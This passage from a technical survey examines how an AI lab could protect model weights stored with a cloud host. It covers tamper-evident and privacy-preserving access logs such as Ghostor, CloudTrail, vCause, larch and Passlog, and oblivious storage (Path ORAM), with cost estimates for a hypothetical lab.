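If a server showed two users different histories, only one of those histories could match the root. To return an old version of a file, the server would have to leave the newer write out of the history, and whoever made that write would notice. The guarantee therefore depends on every honest writer running the check.

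On a standard benchmark, Ghostor handled a fifth to a quarter as many operations per second as an insecure version. The histories alone reduced speed by a factor of 3 to 4, while publishing the root had almost no effect. Computing the root took 2.5 seconds for 10,000 objects and 280 seconds for a million, mostly because the server had to read each object's latest summary from disk. Each operation took several seconds, mostly because of routing through the Tor anonymity network and a computational puzzle that deters abuse. Users then waited minutes for the blockchain to confirm that no attack had occurred.

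This overhead would probably be lower for model weights, because splitting the lab's 24 TB into 10 GB pieces would produce only 2,400 objects. In tests with 1 MiB objects, the secure and insecure versions ran at similar speeds when requests went to different objects. When many requests went to the same object, Ghostor was slower because it had to add them to the history one at a time. This could matter when 200 machines load the same checkpoint.

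Ghostor's histories include reads, so they resemble an access log. But they do not identify the reader, because users with the same rights share a signing key. Sharing keys prevents the server from identifying users, so a lab would have to store names in a separate, encrypted record. The server can still see when each request is made and which object it is for.

### When the provider signs its own log

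Commercial clouds already offer logs with hashes and signatures. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail, Amazon's service for recording activity in a customer's cloud account, hashes every log file it delivers. Once an hour, it delivers a digest file that lists the latest hashes and includes the previous digest's signature. CloudTrail signs each digest with its own private key.

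As with any log that the host signs, CloudTrail's integrity validation exposes edits by the customer but not by the host. AWS could replace old log files, recompute the hashes and sign a new series of digests. AWS also supplies the public key for checking the digests, according to its *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, and the digests are stored in the same bucket as the logs.

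A lab can reduce this risk by copying each digest to its own premises as soon as it arrives. AWS could then no longer rewrite that hour's records without contradicting the digest it signed. However, validation detects only changes made after delivery and, like SecLaaS, misses events that the provider never recorded.

### Detecting omissions from search results

An investigator rarely wants the whole log. If they ask the host for every access to checkpoint 7 in March, the host might return only 40 of the 43 matching records, each with a valid inclusion proof. The proofs show that the 40 records are genuine but don't reveal that three are missing.

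*VCAUSE* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for companies that let a cloud service store and analyse logs from their computers. It assumes that the cloud may alter records or return incomplete results. Each computer arranges its events in Merkle trees sorted by time, with one tree for each file, program or network connection. Another tree, sorted by identifier, combines the roots of these trees. Because the records are in order and each branch includes the range it covers, the cloud can prove that no record lies between two neighbouring ones. The computer regularly signs the top root together with a timestamp and sends this 108-byte commitment to the cloud with the logs.

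vCause also computes hashes along chains of cause and effect, such as a program that reads a file and then opens a network connection. An investigator can use them to check that the cloud has not dropped a step in an attack.

The system added less than 1% to the running time of ordinary programs. In the cloud, it made tracing the later effects of an event 3.36% slower and tracing its causes 8.92% slower. Generating a proof for an analysis with 100,000 points took 49 milliseconds. The extra data increased storage by 6.98% on the larger of two datasets, which averaged 17 million events per computer.

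For weights, a lab could keep one tree per checkpoint, sorted by time, so that the host could not omit an access to checkpoint 7 without being detected. The example lab hardly needs this, because its log for a year is 1.8 GB and an investigator can download all of it, recompute the root and search the records locally. vCause is more useful for the much larger logs of all activity on the machines that hold decrypted weights. Its serious drawback for a lab that distrusts its host is that the cloud has to read the logs to analyse them, and vCause does not address confidentiality.

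### Publishing roots outside the host

An auditor may also suspect the lab itself, for example of rewriting its log before an inspection. *Anchoring* addresses this by publishing roots somewhere that neither the lab nor the host controls. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies it to the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling other software. The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events. It hashes each tree's root together with the previous published value and puts the 32-byte result on a blockchain.

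Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions and measured how often each layer detected the change:

| Attack | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a conflicting version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the final event because no later event depended on it. Conflicting versions of the log were each internally consistent, so only anchoring detected the conflict.

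Recording each event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the same rates, the example lab's 1,825,000 records a year would cost about $126,000 on the main blockchain or $42 on the cheaper network.

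Anchoring is particularly useful when the parties have not agreed on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a witnessed log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper when the parties can choose an auditor in advance, as a lab and its regulator probably could. Publishing a root also does not preserve the records, so if the lab loses its log, the root shows only that a log existed. Completeness is explicitly not a goal of the design.

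### What anchoring reveals about accesses

If a log publishes a root after every 100 records, anyone can estimate the access rate from the publication times. At 5,000 accesses a day, the example lab would publish 50 roots, or one about every 29 minutes. If it then launched a model on 200 machines that renewed their keys every hour, the rate would nearly double, to one every 15 minutes. The host and the lab's competitors could see this without reading any records. The lab could not easily hide its identity, because auditors need to know which blockchain address publishes its roots, and the entries would remain public permanently.

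Publishing at fixed times, as Ghostor does, removes this signal. Publishing one root an hour would cost about $20 a year on the cheaper network. A fixed schedule also makes it obvious when the lab delays publication. Bindschaedler and colleagues list such delays as a weakness of their own design.

Signed tree heads also leak information because they include the number of records. A witness that receives one every hour can subtract the previous number to learn how many accesses took place. The lab could add dummy records so that the log grows by the same number every hour, as part of a wider schedule for hiding its activity. Alternatively, it could publish only a hash of the tree head combined with a fresh random number, and give the tree head and random number to the auditor later. Outsiders would then see one meaningless 32-byte value per hour, but witnesses could no longer check consistency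 as the log grew, so tampering might remain undetected until the audit.

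## Records that a service can store and check without reading

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever someone puts into it, even if it is false or meaningless. If an insider submits an encrypted record that decrypts to random characters or to a colleague's name instead of their own, the hashes and witness signatures protect it as well as they protect a true record. The log's keeper could catch such records by decrypting each one and comparing it with the request, but then the keeper could read the log.

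A lab that trusts its own key server can avoid this conflict. The server already has the requester's identity and the name of the checkpoint, so it can write the record itself, encrypt it and send it to the host. The conflict returns when the lab splits the decryption key among outside trustees. A trustee should release its share only if it receives a correct record, but the lab may not want the trustee to know which checkpoint is in use. Researchers have solved a closely related problem for logins to online accounts.

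### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Both know a computation C and a public input x. The prover also knows a secret w, called the witness, for which C(x, w) = 1, and uses it to produce the proof. A prover without a valid witness has almost no chance of passing the verifier's check. The verifier learns nothing about w except that the prover has it.

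For an access record, x could include the encrypted record and a hash of the request, while w could include the encryption key and the checkpoint's name. C would decrypt the record and test whether the name inside matches the request.

The prover could still cheat by encrypting the record with a throwaway key that no auditor has. A *commitment* prevents this. It is a hash of a value and a random number, which hides the value but stops its maker from later substituting a different one. A user who commits to an encryption key at the start can later prove that each record is encrypted with that key.

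### Larch: no login without a record

*Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses such proofs in larch, short for "login archive". Larch is designed to let people find out which accounts an intruder has entered. When an attacker broke into a supplier of the identity company Okta, the company feared that the attacker had reached 366 organisations, and it took a three-month investigation to find that the attacker had reached two.

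Larch splits the secret for each account between the user's device and a separate log service, so neither can log in alone. The website needs no changes. With FIDO2, a standard for logging in with a cryptographic key instead of a password, larch works as follows:

1. **Enrolment.** The device chooses an archive key, which will encrypt its log records, and sends the log service a commitment to it. The log service creates its share of a signing key.
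2. **Registration.** For each website, the device creates a new share of its own. It gives the website the public key that matches the two shares combined.
3. **Request.** At login, the website sends a random challenge. The device hashes the website's name together with the challenge, and separately encrypts the name with the archive key. It sends both results to the log service with a zero-knowledge proof that they contain the same name and that the key matches the commitment.
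4. **Release.** The log service checks the proof, stores the encrypted name with the time and the device's network address, and returns its part of the signature. The device completes the signature and logs in.
5. **Audit.** The user downloads the records and decrypts them with the archive key.

A thief who controls the device cannot get past step 4 without leaving a correct record. The log service cannot tell whether two logins went to the same website, because it uses the same key share for all of them and receives a new hash and ciphertext each time.

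The password version is closer to key release, because the log service helps the device to recover a secret. Each password has the form

P = a · hˢ

where h is a value computed by hashing the website's random identifier, s is the log service's secret number, and a is a random value on the device. The device needs hˢ but must not reveal h. It therefore sends gʳ and h · gˣʳ, where g is a public value, x is the private archive key and r is a new random number. The log service raises the second value to the power s and returns hˢ · gˣʳˢ. The device knows x, r and the log service's public value gˢ, so it can compute gˣʳˢ, divide it out and obtain the password.

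The two values the device sends are also an encryption of h under the archive key, so the log service can keep the request as its record. A zero-knowledge proof shows that h belongs to one of the user's registered websites without revealing which one.

For the short-lived codes that authenticator apps produce, larch uses garbled circuits, a general method by which two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. This requires much more data. Dauterman and colleagues measured the costs with a four-core client and an eight-core server:

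| | FIDO2 | One-time codes | Passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at login | 150 ms | 91 ms | 74 ms |
| Total time, including advance work | 150 ms | 1.32 s | 74 ms |
| Data exchanged | 1.73 MiB | 65 MiB | 3.25 KiB |
| Size of a record | 88 bytes | 88 bytes | 138 bytes |
| Logins per second per server core | 6.18 | 0.73 | 47.62 |
| Server cost of 10 million logins | $19–38 | $18,086–32,588 | $2.48–4.96 |

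The figures are for 20 accounts with one-time codes and 128 with passwords. With 16 password accounts, a login took 28 ms and used 1.47 KiB.

A lab could replace the password with a checkpoint's decryption key and have a trustee act as the log service. The example lab's twelve checkpoints would count as 16 accounts, because the proof rounds the number up to a power of two. Even at the slower rate for 128 accounts, one core could process the day's 5,000 accesses in 105 seconds.

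Like key release, larch's password version guarantees a record only of the first access, because an intruder's software can log in again without the log service once it has the password. FIDO2 avoids this problem by requiring a new signature for every login, but a signature cannot decrypt a file.

Larch also needs the log service to be available. Dauterman and colleagues suggest using n log services and requiring t of them for each login. The user can log in while at least t services are online, and can audit the complete history while at least n − t + 1 are online. With three services and a threshold of two, the user can still do both when any one service is offline.

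A more serious problem for a lab is that the archive key, x, has two uses. The device needs it to recover a password, but it also decrypts the user's whole history. This is harmless when one person owns both the accounts and the log, but if forty users shared an archive key, each could read the others' records. A lab would need a second encryption of the checkpoint's name under an auditor's public key, plus a proof that both encryptions contain the same name.

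### Private verifiable sequences

Larch hides which website a user visits, but the log service keeps a separate account for each user, which links every record to its user. *Passlog* removes this link with *verifiable private sequences*, which let many users write to one public store without revealing which entries belong together.

Each user has a secret sequence key k. Entry number i goes to the address

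addrᵢ = PRF(k, i)

where PRF is a pseudorandom function, which produces values that look random to anyone without the key. The user can compute all of their own addresses, but to everyone else they are unrelated.

To add entry i, the user proves in zero knowledge that they know the k and i behind the new address, and that the store already contains the address for entry i − 1. Nobody can therefore skip a number or write to another person's sequence. If a user finds entries 0 to 41 and the store proves that it has nothing at the address for entry 42, the user knows the sequence ends at entry 41.

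The website checks a second proof, which shows that the record encrypts the correct text under the key the user committed to at registration and belongs to that user's sequence. The log service also signs the record together with the website's challenge. If the website keeps these signatures for a period such as 48 hours, the user can later expose a log service that signed a record without storing it. Outside auditors can recompute every update to the public store.

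A Passlog login takes 1,025 ms with a four-core client, nearly seven times as long as with larch and FIDO2. About 870 ms of that is spent generating the proofs. The log server can process 20 logins per second per core. Passlog also requires websites to change their software, which makes it hard to introduce on the web but matters little to a lab that writes its own key server.

In a lab, the key server could take the website's role and the host could keep the public store. The host would not know which of the forty users made an entry. The users would need separate sequences, because each new entry must refer to one that the log has already published. In the tests, the log published every three seconds, so 200 machines sharing a single sequence would take ten minutes to request their keys.

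In an emergency, a Passlog user can also add a special entry that closes the sequence, after which the log service refuses further logins from it. If a lab's security team held a copy of each sequence key, it could block a suspect's access to every checkpoint with one entry.

Reading the log can undo some of this privacy. If someone requests several addresses in quick succession, the server can guess that the addresses belong to one user. Passlog therefore supports private lookups, which use two servers that must not cooperate. Each private lookup takes 126 seconds in a store of 10 million records. The example lab could avoid private lookups by downloading its whole log.

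### Identifying the device

A record can be well formed and still misidentify the machine. Many websites show users a list of recent logins that identifies each device by its network address and browser description, which an intruder can falsify. A serial number would be more reliable, but browsers hide it from websites to prevent tracking.

Ortega Pérez, Daffalla and Ristenpart (2025), in *Encrypted Access Logging for Online Accounts*, propose *client-side encrypted access logging*. The device's operating system adds the serial number to each log entry in a form that the website cannot read:

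1. After checking the password, the website sends a new random number and the public keys of the user's other active sessions.
2. A part of the operating system called the encryptor creates keys for the new session and encrypts the serial number with one of them.
3. The encryptor encrypts that key separately for each active session, including the new one.
4. It signs the result and attaches an attestation that a genuine encryptor created the session's keys. Many devices share the same attestation certificate, so the certificate doesn't identify the device.
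5. The website checks the signatures and stores the entry before it completes the login.

Suppose an intruder logs in at night and logs out before the owner logs in the next morning. If no other session was active during the night, the encryptor could not send the key to anyone else. The owner sees that a login took place but cannot find out which device made it.

Ortega Pérez and colleagues proved that this gap is unavoidable in a system made up only of the user's devices and the website. The morning session and the intruder's session start with no shared secret, so any information that lets the morning session read the serial number must come through the website, which could therefore read the number too. Formally, if a protocol fails to return the full history with probability at most ε, a curious website can break the protocol's privacy with an advantage of at least 1 − 2ε.

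The protocol narrows the gap by having each new session pass on any older keys that the same device still holds, padded to hide their number from the website. Active sessions also re-encrypt the keys they hold for newer sessions. The owner can then identify a device if a chain of overlapping sessions connects it to the current session.

In a prototype, the first login took 7 ms, and ten successive logins averaged 146 ms because each session had to process the keys of earlier ones. The security proofs assume that the website follows the protocol. A malicious website could add its own device to the account and receive the keys, although the extra session would be visible to the user's other devices.

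*Trace* (Gerhart, Ortega Pérez and Ristenpart, 2026) closes the gap by adding an independent logging service, which stores verifiable evidence of every login in an encrypted log that only the user can read. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because it covers only the devices and the website. The website's operator doesn't need to know that the log exists. The security analysis covers parties that break the protocol.

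Trace's prototype handles over 10,000 authentications per second on one core, about 200 times larch's rate for passwords. At that speed, the example lab's daily accesses would take half a second to process, so computing power is unlikely to limit a log of this kind.

A lab could also close the gap without a third party. It controls its machines before anyone uses them, so it can install an auditor's public key on each one. The auditor's key would then work like a session that never ends, and the auditor could decrypt the machine's identity in every entry.

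### Letting an investigator search one period

Giving an investigator the key to the whole log reveals far more than most investigations require. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (Davis, Monrose and Reiter, 2004) describes a scheme that lets the log's owner permit searches only for keywords and periods the owner chooses. It uses identity-based encryption, in which any word can serve as a public key and only the holder of a master key can compute the matching private key.

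Each record contains an encrypted pointer for every keyword that describes it. Each pointer leads to the previous record with the same keyword. At the end of each period, the logging server writes an anchor record and encrypts each pointer that leads back into that period once with the keyword and once with a time key for the period.

An investigator looking for accesses to checkpoint 7 in March would receive the private key for "checkpoint 7" and the time keys for March. The search starts at the last anchor in March and follows the pointers backwards. It stops at the start of the month because the investigator has no time key for February. Each pointer also contains a hash of the record it leads to, so a server that changes or omits a record breaks the chain.

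Davis and colleagues tested the method on about 27,000 alerts from an intrusion-detection system and on a synthetic log of 30,000 entries. For a keyword in 5% of the synthetic records, it needed about a tenth as many slow decryptions as an earlier scheme that could not restrict searches by time. For keywords in fewer than 1% of records, it needed about a fortieth as many.

Permissions can combine in unexpected ways because keyword keys and time keys are separate. An investigator who is allowed to search for checkpoint 7 in March, and later for one employee in May, can also search for the employee in March and for checkpoint 7 in May. The logging server sees each record before encrypting it, so a lab would have to give this role to its own key server, not the host. If an intruder takes over the server, the current period's records lose their protection, which is a reason to keep periods short.

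The example lab could use a simpler method and encrypt each day's records with a different key. Handing over the 31 keys for March would reveal all 155,000 records from that month and nothing else.

The key system of Bindschaedler and colleagues is more selective. It derives a key for each period from a master key, and a key for each event from the period's key. An operator can therefore open three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But this protection holds only while the audit is cooperative, because surrendering the master key under an order would expose every event. An auditor who sees only hashes would also struggle to choose which events to request.

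An auditor may not need names. *Proteus* (Goutam, Kippen and colleagues, 2026) protects phone logs by replacing each personal detail with a keyed hash, which is the same each time the detail recurs. The phone then encrypts the hashes with a key that changes daily. An investigator who receives the daily keys can see that two events involve the same person, but cannot recover the name without the hashing key, which never leaves the phone. The median delay was 0.2 ms per message.

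In a lab, an auditor could use this method to notice that one person had opened eleven checkpoints in a night, and only then ask for the person's name. But if the lab had only forty users, the auditor might guess some identities from working hours or holidays. Proteus also opens the records for every day from the chosen start date to the present, so the auditor could not limit a search to March.

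### Who should hold the reading key

If the key server encrypts records with a public key, an intruder who takes over the server cannot read the records it has already encrypted. The matching private key, or *reading key*, decrypts the log, and each possible holder of that key has drawbacks.

The lab's security staff need to read recent records quickly because they, not the host, do the monitoring. But they are also insiders, and one of them could use the log to follow a colleague's work or to check whether an investigator had noticed their own activity.

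An outside auditor is more independent, but would learn about unreleased models and probably could not respond to an alert within minutes. An auditor that held reading keys for several labs would also be an attractive target for attackers.

Several parties could hold the key jointly through transparent decryption, in which trustees decrypt data only after someone has logged a request. Cheval and colleagues note that researchers have proposed it for search warrants and data interception, where the person concerned may want evidence that someone has read their information. If a lab applied it to the access log, every reading of the log would also be recorded. But joint custody is too slow for constant monitoring if people have to approve each request.

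A reasonable compromise is to divide custody of the keys by the age of the records. The security team's software could hold the daily keys for the last 30 days, and the lab could split the key to older records among three trustees, any two of whom could open them, as it might with the key to the weights. Dauterman and colleagues similarly suggest deleting larch's old records or re-encrypting them under a key that the user keeps offline.

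A thief who stole the 30 daily keys could read 150,000 records, or about 4% of a two-year log. The arrangement does not stop security staff from copying records while they can still read them.

### From account logins to weights

Larch, Passlog, client-side encrypted access logging and Trace all protect online accounts. We infer that they could also be used for model weights, but this would require several changes.

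An account owner can look through their own log and spot a login they don't recognise, but nobody at a lab can remember 5,000 accesses a day, many of them by automated services. The lab would need software to compare each record with a list of approved jobs, so that a person examines only the records that match no job.

The lab also has to assume that the registered user may be the attacker. Larch's guarantee covers only accounts that the user registered before an intruder took over the device. An insider who sets up their own access could cheat from the start, for example by keeping a complete key instead of a share. The security team should therefore register every checkpoint and machine before users receive their shares.

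When people share a role, these proofs can't tie a request to one person, and neither can an ordinary log, so each person needs their own key. A trustee could then check a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name is one of the forty authorised names, without learning which one. The proof must also tie the name to the requester's own key, because otherwise an insider could encrypt the name of any colleague on the list.

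A lab can more easily deploy an encryptor because it can install one on its own servers and laptops, while Ortega Pérez and colleagues need the makers of operating systems to adopt theirs. But their protocol relies on the operating system, and a compromised one can put a false serial number into an entry. A lab's administrators can alter the operating systems they manage, so the attestation would have to cover the whole system, not just the encryptor. If employees approve accesses on their own phones, the lab also has to limit what it collects. Goutam and colleagues point out that company computers mostly log work activity, while personal devices can reveal locations, contacts and health information.

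Finally, each outside party that helps to enforce the log can see when requests arrive. In larch, the log service stores the time and network address of every login, and a website that cooperates with the service can match its own login records to the service's by timing. Passlog hides the user's identity but still reveals that a login is taking place. If a lab asked two outside trustees to take part in every key release, neither would need to know which checkpoint was in use, but both could count the day's 5,000 accesses.

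## Hiding which weights are being read

Even if nobody outside the lab learns anything from the access records, the host still sees the reads, which can reveal a great deal even when the data is encrypted. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) cites an attack on an encrypted email archive in which an observer worked out up to 80% of the search queries by watching which stored data the searches accessed.

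### What counts as oblivious

Storage is *oblivious* if the requests that reach the host reveal nothing about which data the user wanted. Stefanov and colleagues use the standard definition. Suppose the lab's software has to carry out M operations on blocks, which are pieces of data of one fixed size:

y = (op₁, a₁, data₁), (op₂, a₂, data₂), …, (opₘ, aₘ, dataₘ)

Each op is a read or a write, a identifies the block, and data is the new content if the op is a write. To carry out a sequence y of these operations, the software sends the host a longer series of requests, A(y), which depends partly on random choices. The scheme is secure if, for any two sequences y and z of equal length, nobody except the client (the machine that makes the requests) can feasibly tell A(y) from A(z). The scheme must also return the right data, except with negligible probability.

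Three reads of the same block of checkpoint 9 must therefore look the same to the host as a read from checkpoint 2, a write to checkpoint 5 and a read from checkpoint 11. The host cannot tell which block the lab wanted, whether it wanted the same one twice, when it last used that block, or whether it was reading or writing.

The definition only requires sequences of equal length to look alike, so the number of blocks can still be a clue to a checkpoint's size. It also doesn't cover when or how often the client makes requests.

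Anonymity is a different property. An anonymous storage system such as Ghostor hides which user made a request but shows the server which object it was for. If all forty users connected through an anonymity network, the host would still see that somebody had fetched all of checkpoint 9. Oblivious storage would hide which checkpoint was fetched, though the host might see that the request came from the safety testers' site.

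McMillion explains in *UtahFS* that the simplest oblivious scheme is to read the entire store and write it all back with new encryption for every operation. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is a family of protocols designed to improve on this by combining a limited number of extra reads with re-encryption and shuffling.

### Path ORAM on a small tree

Path ORAM arranges the host's storage as a binary tree. Each node is a *bucket* that holds a fixed number of blocks. The client fills any empty slots with dummy blocks, which look the same as real ones after encryption.

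The client keeps a *position map*, which assigns every block to a random leaf of the tree, and a *stash*, a small local store for blocks that don't fit in the tree. Every block is always either in the stash or somewhere on the path from the root to its assigned leaf.

This tree holds six blocks, A to F, and each bucket has two places:

```
                      root
                     [A  -]
                 /            \
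             left              right
            [-  -]            [D  -]
           /      \          /      \
       leaf 1   leaf 2   leaf 3   leaf 4
       [B  -]   [C  -]   [E  -]   [F  -]
```

According to the position map, B belongs to leaf 1, A and C to leaf 2, E to leaf 3, and D and F to leaf 4. The stash is empty. To read block C, the client takes four steps:

1. **Remap.** The client finds in the position map that C belongs to leaf 2. It immediately assigns C to a new random leaf, say leaf 3.
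2. **Read the path.** The client downloads every bucket from the root to leaf 2 and decrypts all six places. It finds A, C and four dummies.
3. **Use the block.** The client reads C. If the operation is a write, it replaces C's content.
4. **Write the path back.** Starting at the leaf, the client puts each block as deep as its assignment allows. A moves from the root down to leaf 2. C now belongs to leaf 3, whose path shares only the root with the path the client just read, so C goes into the root. The client fills the other places with dummies, encrypts all six blocks with fresh randomness and uploads them.

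If two other blocks had already filled both places in the root, C would have stayed in the stash until a later access read a path with room for it.

The host sees only that the client read and rewrote the path to leaf 2. If the client wants C again, it will read the path to leaf 3. If it had wanted B and then F, the host would have seen leaf 1 and then leaf 4. The client draws each leaf at random and reveals each draw only once, so all 16 pairs of leaves are equally likely whatever the client reads. In a tree with 2ᴸ leaves, every sequence of M leaves has the same probability, (1/2ᴸ)ᴹ, which is the core of the security proof. Without the re-encryption, the host could recognise C in the root and follow it around the tree.

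The scheme fails if the stash overflows. Stefanov and colleagues proved that with five places per bucket, the probability that more than R blocks remain in the stash after an operation is at most 14 × 0.6002ᴿ. The proof doesn't cover buckets with four places, but they worked well in simulations of about 250 billion accesses. By extrapolation, a stash for 147 blocks would overflow with probability below 2⁻¹²⁸, regardless of how much data the tree holds.

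A client using Path ORAM can also detect tampering by the host with little overhead, because the tree can serve as a Merkle tree. Each bucket then stores a hash computed over its blocks and its two children's hashes, and a client that keeps the latest root hash will detect if the host returns altered or outdated blocks.

### What one checkpoint would cost

ORAM on cloud storage typically uses blocks of 64 to 256 KB, but larger blocks suit weights better. The example lab's 24 TB fills 6 million blocks of 4 MB each. The tree then needs 23 levels, by the rule that Stefanov and colleagues used in their experiments. With four places per bucket, a path contains 92 blocks. The client has to download and upload all of them, so it moves 184 blocks for each one it needs.

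A 2 TB checkpoint consists of 500,000 blocks, so loading it through Path ORAM moves 368 TB. Downloading all twelve checkpoints moves only 24 TB, and also hides which one the lab wanted if the lab always downloads them in the same order and never stops early.

| Method | Data moved | Time at 10 GB a second | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary download | 2 TB | 200 seconds | Which checkpoint the lab read |
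| Path ORAM | 368 TB | 10.2 hours | How many blocks the lab read or wrote |
| Download all twelve | 24 TB | 40 minutes | That the lab read something |
| Download and rewrite all twelve | 48 TB | 80 minutes | That the lab read or wrote something |

The last row corresponds to McMillion's simplest scheme. This scheme is the fairest comparison with Path ORAM because both hide whether an access is a read or a write. It moves less than a seventh as much data as Path ORAM.

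Path ORAM would also use more storage on the host. A full tree of 23 levels has about 8.4 million buckets, which take up 134 TB at four blocks each. The client needs much less storage. Its position map takes 16.5 MB, at 22 bits per block, and a stash of 147 blocks takes 588 MB.

Larger blocks barely help, because doubling the block size removes only one level of the tree. With 64 MB blocks, the tree would have 19 levels, and loading the 2 TB checkpoint would still move 304 TB.

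For reads under about 130 GB, Path ORAM moves less data than a download of all twelve checkpoints. Fetching a single 4 MB block through Path ORAM moves 736 MB, which takes less than a tenth of a second at 10 GB a second. Most of the lab's 5,000 daily accesses are small, so the lab could use Path ORAM for those and download all twelve checkpoints for complete loads, but the host could then tell a complete load from a small read.

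ORAM therefore suits a store of many small items much better than a store of a few huge ones. For example, the messaging service Signal uses Path ORAM on a database of about a billion entries, which reduced the number of servers it needed from 500 to 6, according to *Oblivious RAM*, a16z crypto's description of a talk by Path ORAM co-inventor Elaine Shi.

An investigator may also need only a small part of the access log. Reading one record from two years of the example log through Path ORAM would transfer 176 KB, while downloading the whole log would transfer 3.65 GB. For adding records, a write-only ORAM, which has less overhead, may be enough.

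A lab that finds 24 TB per load too much to download could accept less privacy. It might divide the twelve checkpoints into three groups of four and always download a whole group, which would average 8 TB. The host would learn which group the lab read, but not which checkpoint. The groups have to stay fixed, because if the lab chose new decoys each time it loaded the same checkpoint, the host could soon identify it as the one that kept recurring.

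### Why ORAM cannot be much cheaper

Better engineering can reduce these costs, but only up to a point. Larsen and Nielsen, in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, proved that the average number of blocks moved per operation must grow at least in proportion to

log(nr/m)

where n is the number of blocks, r is the size of a block and m is the size of the client's memory. If the client's memory is small compared with the store, this is essentially log n. Path ORAM already achieves that rate for blocks of a reasonable size, so a better scheme could improve on it only by a constant factor.

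The proof splits a sequence of operations into two halves. Suppose the second half reads exactly the blocks that the first half wrote. The client's memory is too small to hold them all, so during the second half the client must fetch many storage cells that it last touched during the first. The host can count these cells. If the count were much lower for some other sequence, the host could tell the two sequences apart. An oblivious scheme must therefore fetch about as many such cells even when the second half reads something unrelated.

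The same argument applies when each half splits into quarters, each quarter into eighths, and so on. Every fetch counts towards only one split. With n operations, there are about log₂ n levels of splits, and each level adds its own fetches. Splits small enough for the client to remember everything don't count, which is why m appears in the formula.

Goldreich and Ostrovsky, who introduced ORAM, had already proved a logarithmic bound, but only for schemes that move blocks around intact and resist an attacker with unlimited computing power. Larsen and Nielsen removed both restrictions. *Lower Bounds for Multi-Server Oblivious RAMs* reviews results that establish essentially the same bound for weaker adversaries and for differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that allows the host to learn a limited amount.

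The newer bound still makes three assumptions, and loading weights does not fit any of them well.

**Requests arrive one at a time.** A lab that loads a checkpoint knows from the start that it will need all 500,000 blocks. *A Logarithmic Lower Bound for Oblivious RAM (for All Parameters)* (2025) shows that, for very small data items, a scheme given all its requests in advance can average far less than one memory access per operation, while a scheme that receives them one at a time needs a number that grows almost logarithmically. The result doesn't provide a scheme for 4 MB blocks, but the full download also takes advantage of knowing the requests in advance, by serving all 500,000 at once.

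**The client has little memory.** Machines that load a 2 TB checkpoint need at least 2 TB of memory between them. For the example lab, nr/m is then 24/2 = 12, and log₂ 12 is about 3.6, compared with 22.5 for a client that could hold only one block. The formula leaves out a constant, so these figures don't predict traffic, but the limit is much weaker for a client with this much memory.

Larsen and Nielsen's bound applies only when the host stores data without computing on it. Most schemes in which the host also computes move less than a logarithmic number of blocks. *Private information retrieval*, a related technique, works particularly well with a few large files if the lab uses two hosts that don't share information.

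Suppose both hosts store the same twelve encrypted checkpoints, padded to 4 TB each, and the lab wants checkpoint 7. The lab picks a random set of checkpoints, say 2, 5 and 11, and asks one host to combine them with bitwise exclusive-or (XOR). It asks the other host to do the same with 2, 5, 7 and 11. When the lab XORs the two answers, checkpoints 2, 5 and 11 cancel out and checkpoint 7 remains. If the random set already contains checkpoint 7, the lab leaves it out of the other request. Each host sees only a random set, so neither can tell from its own request which checkpoint the lab wants.

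The lab downloads 8 TB instead of 24 TB, but it pays for two copies of the weights, and each host reads 24 TB on average for every load. If the hosts compare their requests, they can identify the checkpoint immediately. Ordinary object storage doesn't combine files on request, so the lab would have to rent machines beside the storage to combine them. No one appears to have tested this method for model weights.

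### Forty users and one secret map

Path ORAM assumes a single client that everyone trusts. If all forty users shared its keys, position map and stash, any one of them could help the host map leaves back to blocks and see what the others were reading. Any user could also decrypt every block with the shared key without leaving an access record. A lab should therefore encrypt each checkpoint under a separate key before storing its blocks in the ORAM, so that reading the weights still requires a logged key release.

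Honest users can also interfere with each other, because every access moves a block and each client then needs the newest position map. Stefanov and colleagues describe a variant in which clients download the map and stash before each access and upload them afterwards. Users then don't have to synchronise their machines, but they still share one key and have to trust one another.

The simplest solution for a lab is a gateway on its own premises that holds the position map and makes all requests to the host. The lab already has to trust its key server, and the gateway could run beside it. But the gateway limits the speed of the whole system, and an intruder who takes it over sees everyone's accesses. Researchers have designed several systems that avoid using a gateway.

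*GORAM* (Maffei, Malavolta and colleagues, 2015) lets the owner of a store give other people permission to read or write particular records. Neither the server nor a dishonest user can read or alter a record without permission. However, Chen and Popa point out in *METAL* that GORAM does not hide access patterns from dishonest users or conceal who owns a file.

This weakness is hard to fix with one server. Chen and Popa cite a proof that a single-server file-sharing system must go through essentially all its files on each access to hide access patterns from dishonest users. In *Titanium*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues estimate that with ten million 16 KB files, every write would rewrite at least 150 GB and take twelve minutes on a solid-state drive. The proof matters less for a lab with twelve checkpoints, because the full download already goes through all of them.

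Metal avoids the limit by having two servers jointly run the ORAM client inside a *secure two-party computation*, a protocol that lets two machines compute a result without either seeing the other's inputs or the intermediate values. Users send requests to this shared client and never hold the position map. Metal protects honest users against any number of dishonest ones, as long as the two servers follow the protocol and don't collude. Users who want to hide their identities must also connect through an anonymity network.

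Chen and colleagues describe an attack that lets a cheating server in Metal read any file. A user colluding with the server requests some file, and the server replaces every candidate in the computation with the encrypted target file. The two servers then decrypt that file and deliver it to the user. The honest server does not detect the swap because all encrypted files look alike.

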